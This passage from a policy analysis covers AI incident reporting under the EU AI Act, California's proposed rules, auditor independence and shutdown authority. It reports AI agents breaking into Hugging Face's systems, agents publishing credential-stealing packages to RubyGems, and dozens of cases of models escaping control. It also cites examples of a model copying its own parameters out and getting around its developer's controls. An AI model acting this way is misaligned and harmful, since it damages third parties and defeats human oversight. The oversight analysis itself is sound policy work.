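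In this example, releasing a harmless model saves $20 million, and releasing a dangerous one allows $100 million of harm that oversight would have prevented. The regulator should therefore accept a rebuttal only if it thinks the model has a less than 20% chance of being dangerous.

### Duties that follow an incident

A law can also use an incident as the trigger for an obligation. For example, a developer would have to report that its model broke into another company's systems, even if nobody had predicted that the model was dangerous. Such a duty could cover models of any size, but existing laws combine it with a compute threshold. In the EU, only providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office.

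OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. It is less clear that it had to, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. EU lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, meaning finished products with a particular use. They later added rules for general-purpose models and relied on the same definition without adapting it. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

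- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. So on a literal reading, this large cyberattack by AI agents was not a serious incident.

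The Commission's guidelines are meant to close this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. One of their examples is a model copying its own parameters out of a secure environment, which suggests the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The EU's code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because reports exist to tell the regulator about risks it can't see, but neither document binds a court.

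The Act's scope creates another gap, because it applies mainly to models on the EU market. An internal OpenAI model that the company did not intend to release was chiefly responsible for the break-in. LawAI argues that the Act covered the incident because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, also took part. The Act might not have covered an attack by internal models alone. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason.

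LawAI recommends that California attach the reporting duty to the developer instead of the model. A company that qualifies as a frontier developer would report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including internal ones and those still in training. This would cover incidents with Claude models trained on fewer than 10^26 operations. It would still miss incidents at a company that had never started a training run above that figure.

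LawAI would also make certain events reportable even if they harm no one. These include theft of an unreleased model's parameters, a model getting around its developer's controls, and an autonomous cyberattack. A developer can observe these events, whereas SB 53 now requires it to judge whether a model's deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state's emergency services office could add categories by regulation.

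OpenAI's proposal is narrower. According to Constantin, it would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. If a model escaped its test environment and staff stopped it before it could threaten anyone else's systems, the developer would have to report the escape under LawAI's list but probably not under OpenAI's proposal.

Wider definitions bring more reports. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has acknowledged 79 incidents in which it lost control of models or models gained access to outside networks, according to Focal News. If ten developers each had as many, the state would have to sort through almost 800 reports.

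A reporting duty can also discourage a company from looking for incidents, so LawAI would require reasonable procedures for detecting them. For the EU, it suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do. Even perfect reporting may come too late, because the first incident may be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. LawAI therefore wants developers to report near misses too.

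### California's November 2026 recommendations

The Hugging Face break-in and similar attacks led Governor Newsom to ask four outside experts for advice on new rules. According to the Governor of California, the resulting report, published on November 18, recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state authority to order an emergency shutdown.

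A standard that applies to every AI company has no misses, but it also covers every harmless developer, so it makes sense only if it is cheap. In the 1,000-model example, oversight of the 859 models that met neither the compute nor the revenue test was worthwhile only below about $470,000 per model. Basic record-keeping might cost less than that, but continuous independent testing of an advanced model almost certainly would not. The governor's announcement refers in places to "powerful" models and "dangerous" systems, and a bill that reserved the expensive duties for them would need a trigger to identify them.

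Independent testing would be a large change from current law. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and an audit under it would count as relevant evidence if someone later sued the company. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Moses explains that neither law requires developers to get an audit. The governor has told agencies to implement both laws faster.

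The experts also want to change who chooses the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The report recommends that California license auditors, revoke the licenses of those that lack independence or expertise, and consider having the state assign auditors to companies.

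*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that supports this last idea. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Checking the work of someone who audits AI models would also be harder than checking a pollution reading, because two competent teams may disagree about what a model can do, while a second inspector can measure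 the same chimney.

Other recommendations concern what happens after something goes wrong. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, and those with large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. Shutdown authority would reduce the harm from a miss, because the state could act against a model that no trigger had identified. It would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

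None of this takes effect unless the legislature enacts it. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", according to Lost Coast Outpost. Both would help the state respond to a dangerous model after an incident. His pledge did not include baseline standards or independent testing, which could identify such a model earlier.
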